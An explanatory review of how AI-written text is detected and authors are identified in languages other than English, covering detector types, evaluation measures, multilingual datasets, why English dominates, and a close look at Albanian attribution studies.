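# Detecting AI-written text and identifying authors in languages other than English

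## The tasks, the detectors and the measures

Detecting AI-written text means trying to tell, from the writing alone, whether a person or a language model produced it. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word; ChatGPT runs on one. Detection is a young branch of authorship analysis, which tries to identify who wrote a text from its style. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the frequencies of small words such as "and" and "to" to test whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the twelve *Federalist Papers* that both men claimed. Stamatatos (2008), in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*, considers their study the most influential in the field. Detection and authorship analysis have since partly merged. PAN, a workshop series that has run open competitions in text forensics since 2007, launched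 its AI-detection contest in 2024 as the successor to a long run of authorship contests (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*).

Most detectors are built for and tested on English text. Studies in other languages differ in the task they set, the kind of detector they use and the measure they report, so readers can easily mistake a result for one task, detector or measure for evidence about another.

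### Four tasks

Machine-text detection determines whether a language model wrote a text, such as a Serbian essay submitted to a lecturer in Belgrade. Authorship attribution picks the writer of a text from a list of candidates. If an unsigned column turns up in a newspaper's archive and five columnists worked there that year, the software chooses the one whose signed columns it most resembles. Authorship verification determines whether two texts have the same author, for instance whether the person who wrote a set of signed letters also wrote an anonymous threat. Generator attribution identifies which language model, if any, wrote a text, so a suspicious product review might be attributed to GPT-4, Llama or a person.

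Attribution always picks a name from a list of candidates, even when the real author is not on it. The task is easier when the list is short, and random guessing among five candidates is right 20% of the time. A study's accuracy (the share of texts it assigns correctly) therefore means little without the number of candidates.

*The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that detection is a verification problem. Most researchers instead build detectors as if it were attribution with two candidates, "human" and "machine", which the paper considers a mistake. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate the writing of one person, A, from the output of a language model. Given a text by another person, B, it must assign the text to either A or the model, and if it chooses the model, B is wrongly accused of using AI. Adding B's writing to the human examples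 doesn't prevent the same error with the next unfamiliar writer, and nobody can collect a representative sample of everything people write. The paper argues that this explains why new detectors regularly beat the latest benchmarks, yet OpenAI shut down its own detector six months after launch, citing a lack of accuracy.

They concede that the two-candidate approach works well for now, because machine text still tends to lie far from typical human text. Their measurements suggest that the gap is closing. Most of the models had a less varied vocabulary than human writers, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 had a more varied one. Verification also has a weakness, because a language model is not one author with one style, and some prompts made even GPT-3.5's vocabulary more varied than that of human writers. The argument is still strong across languages, because if the human examples are all in English,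 every writer of Urdu or Albanian is in B's position.

### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector uses stylometry, which represents each text as a row of numbers measuring features such as average sentence length or the frequency of "of". A classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples, then looks for the boundary that best separates one author's rows from another's, or human rows from machine rows. The most useful words are articles, prepositions and pronouns, which writers use largely without thinking and whatever the topic. Stamatatos explains that a few hundred words are therefore enough to tell authors apart, whereas sorting texts by subject takes several thousand. Character n-grams, which are runs of a fixed number of characters, are also commonly used. For example, "style" contains the three-character runs "sty", "tyl" and "yle". A misspelling leaves most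 of a word's runs intact.

One well-known recipe, John Burrows's Delta, skips the classifier. For each of the most frequent words (originally 150) it computes a z-score, which is how far a text's use of that word lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the two sets of z-scores:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(disputed text, word i) − z(candidate, word i)|

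The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. The method works well on texts of at least 1,500 words but is less accurate on shorter ones.

It is doubtful that stylistic features carry over from one kind of text to another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites work in which El Attar and colleagues tested 284 features on 27 models and ten domains (kinds of text, such as news or essays). Only measures of lexical density, roughly the share of content words, stayed stable. Studies that chose their features using one type of text report high scores on that type but did not test any other.

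Statistical detectors, also called zero-shot detectors, need no labelled examples. They run a text through a language model and score how predictable it is, usually by its perplexity, which is low when the model gives each word a high probability. Machine text tends to score low because models write by choosing likely words. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes small edits to a text and measures how they affect its probability. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains that machine text tends to be near a local peak in probability, so most edits make it less likely. Binoculars adds a second model to calibrate the first model's score.

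These detectors depend on a reference model, and *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) points out that the score doesn't show which properties of the text produced it. In languages other than English, the dependence on a reference model is the bigger concern, because a model trained on little Albanian, for example, may well assign high perplexity to ordinary Albanian prose, whoever wrote it.

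A fine-tuned detector starts as a language model, often RoBERTa, already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. Developers train it further on texts labelled "human" or "machine", and it learns its own cues for telling them apart. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, call these detectors the state of the art and note that they need substantial labelled data. They work best on texts that closely resemble their training texts. Bevendorff and colleagues list earlier studies that found these detectors failing on texts from other domains, texts from newer model families and texts by language learners.

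### What the scores mean

Nearly every detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. In an invented example, a detector scores 200 texts, 100 written by people and 100 by language models, and a higher score means a text looks more machine-written. The scores are grouped into bands, and a cut-off at the bottom of a band flags every text in that band and above it.

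| Score | Human texts in band | Machine texts in band | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and over | 2 | 60 | 2 | 60 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 60 to 79 | 6 | 25 | 8 | 85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 40 to 59 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 20 to 39 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 98 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| under 20 | 60 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With the cut-off at 60, the detector flags 85 of the 100 machine texts, so its true positive rate, also called recall, is 85% and its false negative rate is 15%. It also flags 8 of the 100 human texts, a false positive rate of 8%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that came from a machine, here 85 out of 93, or 0.91. It would fall if machine texts were rarer than human ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.91 × 0.85 ÷ (0.91 + 0.85) = 0.88, and it is low if either of them is low.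 Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for machine texts and the F1 for human texts.

AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the share of all pairs of one human text and one machine text in which the machine text has the higher score, with a pair counted as half if both scores fall in the same band. Here the count is 9,445 out of 10,000 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

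A detector with an AUC of 0.94 can still wrongly flag many people. A university that wants to catch 95 of the 100 machine texts has to set the cut-off at 40, which also flags 20 of the 100 people who wrote their own work. Raising the cut-off to 60 reduces the number of people wrongly flagged to 8, but F1 is 0.88 at both cut-offs. To wrongly flag only 2 people, the university has to miss 40 machine texts.

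A change of language can do the same damage without changing the AUC. Suppose every text in another language, human or machine, scores 20 points higher. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the cut-off of 60 chosen on English texts now flags 20 human writers in 100 instead of 8.

Some measures shift between languages. One is intrinsic dimension, roughly how many independent directions a text's words spread across once a model has turned them into numbers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites work by Tulchinskii and colleagues, who found that human text averages about 9 in alphabetic languages and about 7 in Chinese, with machine text roughly 1.5 lower in each case. Typical human Chinese, at about 7, therefore scores below typical machine text in an alphabetic language, at about 7.5, and a single cut-off of 8 would label both as machine-written.

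A false positive rate at a stated cut-off is more useful than an AUC alone to anyone who might act on a detector's result. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) evaluated entries on false positive and false negative rates, F1, AUC and C@1, a version of accuracy that gives partial credit for leaving hard cases undecided.

These scores don't show which features of a text a detector relied on. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten English collections of scientific texts and trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as the rates of line breaks and punctuation, with no information about which words a text contained. On three collections of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, it reached a macro-F1 between 0.951 and 0.997. The best of the three dedicated detectors they ran reached 0.868 on those collections. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks and double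 spaces of their source files, while the machine abstracts were mostly clean blocks of text. In one collection, the rule that a text with a double space is human was right 99% of the time.

They then re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing any words. For one widely used public detector, the average machine score on the arXiv abstracts fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than after a placebo edit of the same sort. Their results also complicate the ranking of the three families, because Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, beat their fine-tuned model on all ten collections. Anyone who scrapes human texts from a website and generates the machine texts separately risks the same artefact in other languages, such as Urdu or Serbian.

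### "Multilingual" and "low-resource"

Researchers use "multilingual" for quite different study designs. Many studies of languages other than English train and test a detector in a single language, so they are multilingual only in the loosest sense. If a detector trained on Urdu articles does well on other Urdu articles, the method can work in Urdu, given enough labelled Urdu text. Other studies train one detector on many languages and test it on new texts in the same languages. A good result shows that one detector can work across those languages, although an average score can hide a language in which it fails.

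In the harder design, a detector is trained on some languages and tested on others, for example trained on English, Spanish and Russian and tested on Albanian. Its performance on the new languages is called cross-lingual transfer, and this is the figure that matters for languages with no labelled data. Statistical detectors are not trained on labelled data, so their performance in a new language depends on whether the reference model handles that language well and whether a cut-off set on English still works.

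A low-resource language is one with few digital texts, datasets and software tools, however many people speak it. Urdu is the standard example. It had 246 million speakers in 2026, 78 million of them native, according to Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. That is more than Russian, at 210 million, and nearly twice as many as German. Yet *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 studies from 2015 to 2024 that apply deep learning alone to attribution, and none is on Urdu, though the review covered only articles published in English and may have missed some work. Albanian and Serbian are far smaller, with about 7.5 million native speakers of Albanian in a 2017 count and 8.2 million of Serbian in one from 2022–23.

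A shortage of data and language tools limits which detectors a researcher can build. A fine-tuned detector needs labelled texts, and a statistical one needs a model trained on enough text in the language. Stamatatos sorted stylometric features by the tools they require. Word frequencies need a tokeniser, which cuts text into units such as words, and even this step is hard in Chinese. Sentence structure needs software that labels parts of speech and parses grammar. Counting spelling mistakes needs a spell checker, and in 2008 many languages still lacked an accurate one. Character n-grams of a fixed length need only the text, but they give the classifier far more features to handle.

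## Which languages have been studied, and why English dominates

Researchers have studied English far more than any other language. In work on human authors, the gap is widest in verification. Habib and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on attribution and verification from 2015 to 2024. Of the 59 that dealt only with attribution, 25 used English alone according to the review's text, or 29 according to its tables. Arabic and Bangla followed with four or five each. Of the 22 that dealt only with verification, 21 used English and one used Urdu.

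### Coverage by task

Authorship attribution needs a collection of texts by several known writers, and researchers working in languages other than English have usually had to build their own. For Bangla, the world's seventh most spoken language, *Authorship Attribution in Bangla Literature (AABL) via Transfer Learning using ULMFiT* (Khatun, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) presents 17,966 samples by 16 authors, collected from an online library. Most earlier Bangla datasets had three to six authors. For Romanian, *A Comparison of Several AI Techniques for Authorship Attribution on Romanian Texts* (Avram and Oltean, 2022) introduces ROST, a collection of 400 texts by ten authors. *Automatic authorship attribution in Albanian texts* (Misini, Canhasi and colleagues, 2024) presents the first such collection for Albanian.

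A larger study, *Authorship Attribution and Author Profiling of Lithuanian Literary Texts* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Utka and Šarkutė, 2015), reached 89.2% accuracy with 100 candidate authors. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the 100 authors contributed only 186 works, cut into snippets of 2,000 characters. Snippets of one novel could therefore appear in both the training and the test data, where the names of its characters would reveal the author.

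*Sui Generis* (Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov, 2024) tested four language models on Latin sermons by 22 authors of the third to seventh centuries. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two strongest models, was right 72% of the time about whether two passages of about 500 words had the same author. Guessing would be right half the time.

PAN's 2015 verification contest included Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts as well as English ones. Four verification papers in the review by Habib and colleagues used PAN data from 2014 or 2015, but the review lists all four as English.

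Much of the work on detecting AI-written text outside English comes from shared tasks, which are open contests where teams compete on a dataset released by the organisers. RuATD 2022 covered Russian, AuTexTification 2023 covered Spanish, and CLIN33 covered Dutch. IberAuTexTification 2024 covered English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Some research groups have built their own datasets. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) assembled 340,000 Russian texts and 249,000 English texts in *LLMTrace*. Bogdanov, Georgiev and colleagues (2026) assembled 210,621 Bulgarian texts, including some that people and models wrote together, in *Detecting AI-Generated Bulgarian Text*. *IndicDetect* (2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and a 2024 study by Üyük and colleagues covers English, Turkish, Hungarian and Persian.

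Many other languages appear mainly in multilingual datasets. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) covers seven languages, *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covers 22, and *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) covers seven from Central Europe.

The table gives an example for each task. A dash means that the review and the dataset papers list no such study, though one may exist.

| Language | Attribution | Verification | AI-text detection |
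|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | Misini and colleagues | — | — |
| Arabic | Books by 7 authors | Poetry | M4 |
| Bangla | Khatun and colleagues | — | — |
| Basque, Catalan, Galician | — | — | IberAuTexTification 2024 |
| Bulgarian | — | — | Bogdanov and colleagues |
| Chinese | Poems by 20 poets | — | M4 |
| Croatian | Newspaper texts by 25 authors | — | Macko and Kopal |
| Czech, Slovak | — | — | Macko and Kopal |
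| Dutch | Student essays by 145 authors | PAN 2015 | CLIN33 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Telugu | — | — | *IndicDetect* |
| Latin | Schmidt and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues | — |
| Lithuanian | Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues | — | — |
| Persian | A 2024 dataset | Persian books | Üyük and colleagues |
| Polish | Prose by 20 writers | — | Macko and Kopal |
| Portuguese | 600 articles by 20 authors | — | IberAuTexTification 2024 |
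| Romanian | Avram and Oltean | — | MultiSocial |
| Russian | Literary texts by 82 authors | Student articles against GPT-4 texts | RuATD 2022, LLMTrace |
| Slovenian | Literary texts, in a set of 7 European languages | — | Macko and Kopal |
| Spanish | PAN 2018 fan fiction | PAN 2015 | AuTexTification 2023 |
| Turkish | Columns by 7 authors | — | Üyük and colleagues |
| Urdu | Columns by 94 authors | UACV-22 | M4 |

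### The main multilingual datasets for detection

M4 pairs human and machine texts on the same titles or questions in seven languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Russian and Urdu. An extended version, M4GT-Bench, added German and Italian. Two large contests then drew on this material. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) had an English track and a multilingual track with nine languages. Its successor, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025), covered 21 languages across its training and test data. Six of these, including Hebrew, Kazakh and Vietnamese, appeared only in the test data.

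Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) designed *MULTITuDE* to measure cross-lingual transfer. They took news articles in 11 languages and had eight language models write articles to match the headlines. The first version had training data only in English, Spanish and Russian. For each of these, the researchers added two related test languages, such as Dutch and German for English. They also tested on Arabic and Chinese, which aren't related to any of the three.

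Detectors trained on the English part had an average F1 of 0.93 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. The best detector, trained on all three training languages, still wrongly flagged 26% of human texts. Three statistical detectors, including DetectGPT, labelled every text as machine-written at the default cut-off. Their accuracy was 89% because 89% of the test texts were machine-written. Later versions added languages, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports tests on 18 languages.

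MultiSocial has 472,097 short texts from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Seven language models each paraphrased about 58,000 human posts three times. The best fine-tuned detector had an AUC of 0.98 on the whole test set, while no statistical detector scored above 0.75.

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest of these datasets and the most even across languages. It contains 3.46 million texts in eight languages, with the same six kinds of text and the same four generators in each.

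| Dataset | Languages | Kinds of text | Generators | English share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 7 | 5 in English, 1 in each other language | 6 in English, 1 or 2 elsewhere | 70% |
| MULTITuDE, first version | 11 | News | 8 | 60% |
| SemEval-2024 Task 8, multilingual | 9 | Uneven | Uneven | 77% |
| GenAI Task 1, multilingual | 21 | Uneven | Uneven | 91% |
| MultiSocial | 22 | Social media, uneven by platform | 7 | 12% |
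| DetectRL-X | 8 | 6 | 4 | 13% |

The shares are for training texts, except for M4, where the figure covers the whole dataset.

### Why scores in two languages are rarely comparable

If a detector scores higher on M4's Urdu texts than on its English ones, the cause could be the language, the genre or the generator, and the data can't separate the three. The Urdu texts are all news, and ChatGPT wrote all the machine texts among them. The English texts include Reddit answers, how-to guides and peer reviews, with machine texts from six generators. Macko and Kopal call comparisons between languages in both contests "inherently biased" for this reason.

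The Italian data show how badly language can be confounded with other factors. In SemEval-2024 Task 8, Italian appeared only in the test set, and all its machine texts came from LLaMA 2, which had written none of the training texts. A detector's failure on Italian could therefore come from the new language, the new generator, or both. In the GenAI contest, the multilingual training set had 4,174 machine-written Italian texts and no human ones, so a detector could classify them all correctly by labeling every Italian text as machine-written. German was nearly as unbalanced, with 231 human texts and 4,462 machine ones.

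MultiSocial avoids much of this because the same seven models generated the text in every language, but its mix of platforms varies by language. On English posts, the statistical detectors had an average AUC of 0.90 on Discord and 0.76 on Gab. The Russian data has no Discord posts, so the Russian average leaves out the platform where detection was easiest in English.

Language models also write some languages worse than others. LLaMA, which Meta had not trained on Arabic or Chinese, often failed to answer in those languages when the MULTITuDE team prompted it. Bogdanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models mixed Russian words and grammar into Bulgarian. Such text is easier to detect, so a detector that scores well on it may not catch fluent Bulgarian from a newer model.

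MULTITuDE's drop from 0.93 to 0.69 is better evidence of a language effect than most published gaps, because the kind of text and the set of generators stay the same while the language changes.

### How large the imbalance is

Six of the nine earlier benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compare with DetectRL-X cover a single language. The largest of the nine, RAID, has about 6.3 million texts, 85 times as many as MULTITuDE's 74,000. The six single-language benchmarks have about 7.2 million texts in total, while the three multilingual ones have about 0.44 million, including some in English.

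In attribution, the number of authors matters as much as the number of texts. Among the corpora that Misini and colleagues list, the Reuters corpus of English news has 2,361 authors, while the Urdu corpus has 94, the Chinese one 20, the Bangla one 16, and the Turkish and Arabic ones 7 each. Some English corpora are small too, such as a *Guardian* collection with 13 authors. But English also has PAN's 2020 collection of fan fiction, by about 278,000 authors.

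The gap is narrowing for some large languages with plenty of text online. LLMTrace has more Russian text than English, and MultiSocial's training set has slightly more Spanish than English. But MultiSocial has only 219 texts in Scottish Gaelic, all for testing.

### What keeps English ahead

The dataset papers directly document three causes of English's dominance: a shortage of usable human text in other languages, language models built mainly for English, and shared tasks that draw researchers towards English. Publishing in English and the market for detection tools probably also matter, but the evidence for them is indirect.

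Human-written text can be scarce, restricted in use, or hard to extract. Schmidt and colleagues could not release their full Latin corpus because part of it came from a proprietary edition, so they published only the sampled passages. Misini and colleagues chose newspaper columns partly because columns have fewer restrictions on use. The Bulgarian team took academic articles from a university library, but free software scrambled the text of the PDF files, so they paid for a Microsoft service to extract it. Macko and Kopal left Slovak and Slovenian out of their training data because there were too few social media posts in either language.

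A shortage of text only partly explains why English dominates. M4's Urdu source held 107,881 human-written news texts under an open licence, but the dataset uses only 3,000 of them. M4 also uses 3,000 texts from most of its English sources, but it has five English sources and uses six generators for English. The Urdu portion was probably limited by a lack of other kinds of Urdu text, or of money and people to generate and check more.

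English got a head start because of the language models researchers used. Until about 2023, as Macko and colleagues note in the MULTITuDE paper, most detection research used GPT-2, GPT-J and similar models, which were trained on English. Researchers had little machine-written text worth detecting in languages such as Czech or Arabic. This obstacle has largely gone, because current models write fluently in dozens of languages.

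The tokeniser is a more lasting problem. Many models build their vocabulary from byte sequences that are frequent in their training text. If most of that text is English, a common English word is often a single token, while a Greek or Polish word is split into several. According to *Luminol-AIDetect*, this makes probability estimates less stable, and the statistical detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT "largely collapse" outside English, especially in non-Latin scripts and languages with many accented letters.

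The MultiSocial results fit the tokeniser account less well. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.80 on English and 0.64 on Ukrainian, as the account predicts, but 0.79 on Greek. LLM-Deviation, another statistical detector, used the English-trained GPT-J and scored 0.94 on Hungarian but 0.80 on English. The disagreement may arise partly because *Luminol-AIDetect* reports error rates, which depend on a cut-off, while the MultiSocial figures are AUCs, which do not. This evidence is about how well detectors work, and it is only a guess that poor results also discourage people from studying those languages.

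Shared tasks shape what people work on because they supply free data, a deadline and a score to beat. At least 11 of the 22 verification-only papers in the review by Habib and colleagues used PAN data, and the review classes all 11 as English. Contests with two tracks are better evidence of a preference for English, since every team could use both datasets. In SemEval-2024 Task 8, 126 teams entered the English track and 59 the multilingual one. The GenAI contest was closer, with 36 and 26. The multilingual tracks were probably more work, so preference doesn't explain the whole gap. Shared tasks have also brought teams to other languages, including Russian (RuATD), Spanish (AuTexTification) and Dutch (CLIN33).

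Publication in English distorts both the research and our picture of it. The review by Habib and colleagues covered only papers in English, so it would have left out a study of Persian authorship written in Persian, however good it was. Other reviewers who search in English will miss the same work, and so, probably, will people looking for papers to cite. Researchers who study their own language often publish in English anyway, as with the Bulgarian, Lithuanian and Albanian papers. How much the choice of language studied affects a paper's acceptance or citations is an open question.

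The market is the least certain cause. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, chose eight languages that are common in commerce. They included German and French but not Hindi, Bangla or Urdu, which suggests that commercial importance counted for more than the number of speakers. However, this is only one benchmark, and it doesn't show how detection companies spend their money. A research institution's own priorities can also matter more than the market. MULTITuDE, MultiSocial and CEAID all come from the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia, whose researchers chose 20 of MultiSocial's 22 languages to suit their own projects, which probably explains why Slovenian and Croatian are in it.

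### Why speakers of other languages study English

Habib and colleagues suggest that English dominates verification partly because people with different native languages use it as a common language. A doctoral student in Bucharest who tests a new detector on English can download a large dataset, compare the result with dozens of published scores, and expect reviewers to understand the examples. To test it on Romanian, the student might have to build a dataset, find earlier results to compare with, and persuade reviewers who can't read the texts that the data are sound. English is therefore the sensible choice, and choosing it gives the next student one more English result to compare with.

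The contests fit this account. Teams from the University of Bucharest and Sharif University in Tehran entered the English track of SemEval-2024 Task 8. Neither team could have worked on its own language there, because the multilingual track did not include Romanian or Persian.

International teams have another reason to use English, since it may be the only language all their members can read. M4 tested how well six annotators could spot machine-generated text. Two were native speakers of Chinese, two of Russian and one of Bulgarian, and the sixth was a native English speaker who also knew Arabic. M4 has texts in all five languages, but the annotators judged only English ones, from Reddit and arXiv. The Bulgarian speaker got 7 of 17 Reddit texts right.

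## Albanian: identifying newspaper columnists and novelists

Albanian is the main language of Albania and Kosovo, and ethnic Albanians in neighbouring countries speak it too. In an early study from 2011, Paci and colleagues matched 40 of 43 texts from books (93%) to the right author out of four, according to Misini's doctoral thesis, *Authorship Analysis in Albanian Texts* (2024). Misini, Kadriu and Canhasi (2023), in *A3C*, then compiled a corpus of newspaper columns from the web. The main published study, by Misini and colleagues in 2024, adds literary works to that corpus and calls the result A3C-e. It shows that ordinary attribution methods, developed mostly on English, work well on Albanian. It is less clear how much of their success comes from recognising an author's style.

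### Building the corpus

The columns come from Albanian-language news sites, mainly Koha, Telegrafi, Syri, Java News, Shenja and Portalb. A program downloaded them, and the team removed duplicates and left out anything behind a paywall. This gave 8,234 columns by 50 authors, averaging 924 words each. "Column" here covers news articles and analysis as well as opinion pieces.

For the literary part, the team scanned books by ten contemporary authors at the University of Prizren's library, favouring authors with many books there. Software converted the images to text, and people corrected the errors by hand. This produced 7,684 samples averaging 624 words. Nearly all of them must be excerpts from longer books, since there are about 768 per author, although the paper describes them as literary works.

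The team scanned only some of the pages to respect copyright. The paper describes this as every fifth page, but the corpus seems too large for that. The best-represented author contributes 1.49 million words, which at one page in five would mean about 7.5 million published words, or 75 novels of 100,000 words each. The team probably scanned more than a fifth of the pages, perhaps in alternating blocks, in which case many samples come from neighbouring pages of the same book.

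### The features and the two strategies

Misini and colleagues measured 1,526 features of each text. Of these, 1,072 are lexical, such as the frequencies of letters, short runs of characters, common words and long words. Another 422 are morphological, including the share of nouns, the most common sequences of parts of speech, the 100 most frequent function words (words like "and" and "of") and the balance between singular and plural. To measure the morphological features, the team had to train its own software for labelling parts of speech, which reached an F1 of 0.97. The other 32 features are structural, such as sentence length, the number of lines and two readability formulas.

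As an alternative, the team used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a word a high weight in a text if it is frequent there and rare in the rest of the corpus. It requires no knowledge of Albanian grammar.

Some classifiers can only choose between two options, so the study tested two ways of using them to choose among many authors. The one-vs-one strategy trains a classifier for every pair of authors and picks the author chosen most often. This takes 45 classifiers for ten novelists and 1,225 for 50 columnists. The one-vs-rest strategy trains one classifier per author to separate that author from everyone else, and picks the author whose classifier gives the highest confidence score.

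The team ran five algorithms at their default settings with ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the texts, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until each tenth has been the test set once. The score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each author in proportion to their number of texts. The best-represented novelist has eight times as many words as the least represented.

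### The scores

XGBoost was the strongest algorithm on the hand-made features. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and reached an F1 of 0.982 on literary works and 0.905 on columns. The table gives one-vs-rest scores for the classical methods and, for the neural networks, the better of two runs, one with function words and one without.

| Method | Literary works, 10 authors | Columns, 50 authors | Both together |
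|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, linear support vector classifier | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| XGBoost, all hand-made features | 0.982 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| XGBoost, lexical and morphological | 0.978 | 0.905 | 0.930 |
| XGBoost, lexical only | 0.972 | 0.853 | 0.906 |
| XGBoost, morphological only | 0.931 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| XGBoost, structural only | 0.834 | 0.635 | 0.713 |
| fastText | 0.977 | 0.904 | 0.934 |
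| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.976 | 0.851 | 0.908 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.966 | 0.814 | 0.888 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.941 | 0.633 | 0.742 |

Lexical features did best of the three hand-made groups, though they make up 70% of the features. The simple word weights beat all 1,526 hand-made features in every setting, which is encouraging for work on languages without a part-of-speech tagger.

fastText, a small neural network that builds words out of character sequences, came close to XGBoost. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, large models pretrained on about a hundred languages, did worse on columns. One possible reason is length. Both models normally read at most 512 tokens at a time, and Albanian words often take more than one token each. Unless the team split the columns, the models saw less than half of an average one.

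One-vs-rest usually worked better than one-vs-one. On newspaper columns, it raised XGBoost's best score from 0.845 to 0.905. Decision trees did worse under one-vs-rest. With TF-IDF, their score fell from 0.801 to 0.500.

The score for both kinds of text together is a weak test of whether the method copes with variety, because novels and columns are easy to tell apart. In the thesis, several algorithms separated literary works, columns and social media posts with an F1 of 1.00. A classifier that first recognised a text as a column would only have to choose among the columnists. If XGBoost recognised the kind of text perfectly, its score on the mixed corpus would be the average of its two separate scores, weighted by the number of texts, which is 0.939. It scored 0.943. A stronger test would train on an author's novels and test on the same author's columns.

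### Topic, newspaper and book

A columnist who always writes about football is easy to identify by topic alone. Misini and colleagues accept that something similar happens with columns, where they think the classifier gains more from vocabulary than from writing style. When they examined individual predictions, certain nouns were among the most influential features.

The best evidence on this point is contradictory, because the paper's results table and text conflict on whether the top TF-IDF scores came with or without function words. The difference matters because function words carry style and content words carry topic. According to the table's legend, the team removed the function words. If so, removing them raised the score on columns from 0.900 to 0.944, which suggests that much of the score came from topic. In the text, however, the team attributes the top literary score to keeping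 the function words and concludes that they help to tell authors apart.

The hand-made features give better evidence that style matters. Without any lexical features, XGBoost still scored 0.947 on literary works and 0.865 on columns, where guessing among 50 columnists would be right about 2% of the time. The remaining features were mostly grammar, function words and sentence length, which depend much less on the subject. So the classifiers probably did pick up style, and topic explains only part of the result.

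The sources of the texts are still a problem despite that argument. If most columnists each wrote for a single site, the site's formatting and house style could identify a small group of candidates. The features include counts of blank lines, white space and special characters, which vary between websites for reasons unrelated to the author. The arXiv abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined had the same weakness. The Albanian team cleaned its texts, which should have reduced the risk, but its paper reports no test on a site absent from the training data.

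The literary scores have a more serious problem, which the Lithuanian study of 100 authors shared. The paper mentions no rule for keeping pieces of one book together when dividing the corpus. If a novel yields 50 pieces and the division is random, about 45 will be in the training data and five in the test data, and names can again give the author away. The 0.982 therefore shows that the software can match a passage to other passages, probably including some from the same book, but not how well it would identify the author of a new novel. Splitting the corpus by whole documents avoids this.

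Misini's thesis tested part of this concern on another version of the corpus, A3C3. It has 30 literary authors, 52 columnists and 44 Facebook users, or 122 people in all because a few appear in more than one group. With TF-IDF, the best F1 was 1.00 on literary works, 0.998 on columns and 0.999 on all 122 authors together. Surprisingly, scores rose as the number of literary authors tripled. Longer texts may partly explain this, but so may leakage between training and test data. The mixed corpus has 1,107 samples, but its learning curve runs to about 5,000 training texts, so the classifier evidently worked on pieces cut from those samples.

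Misini then removed capitalised words, which include the names of characters and public figures, and ran a linear classifier again:

- On columns, the TF-IDF score fell from 0.998 to 0.982.
- On all authors together, it fell from 0.999 to 0.970.
- On social media posts, a model based on plain word counts fell from 0.998 to 0.943.

Names were therefore not the main reason for the high scores. But the test left in every lower-case word about a plot or a political quarrel, and it did not separate pieces of the same book. Misini also attributes some of the remaining errors to authors who wrote on similar topics, as one would expect if topic contributed to the scores.

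### Two letters and two dialects

Many people type Albanian's "ë" as "e" and "ç" as "c" because few use an Albanian keyboard layout. In *Albanian Language Identification in Text Documents*, Hoxha and Baxhaku (2017) measured how much this affects a simpler task than identifying authors, which is recognising that a text is in Albanian. They replaced both letters throughout 4,575 news articles.

The accuracy of langid.py, a widely used tool, fell from 95% to 65% on article titles, which average 65 bytes. LangDetect's fell from 96% to 83%. Both stayed above 99.8% on full articles, because a long text contains enough evidence besides the two letters, which a short text may depend on.

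Hoxha and Baxhaku then retrained langid.py on articles in which they had randomly replaced about half of the "ë"s and "ç"s. Accuracy on titles without the letters rose to 99.8%. Part of that gain may come from an easier task, because their training data covered only Albanian and English, while the original tool chooses among 97 languages. They also simulated the misspelling in edited news, and real social media posts have other irregularities.

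A writer's habit of never typing "ë" is legitimate evidence of authorship, but the letter can also mislead a classifier. The same person may type "ë" on a computer and not on a phone, an editor may restore it before publication, and the software that converts scanned books to text may lose the dots. Misini and colleagues measure the frequency of each letter, so their features would reflect all of these differences. Misini's thesis adds separate counts for letters with diacritics and for dialect words.

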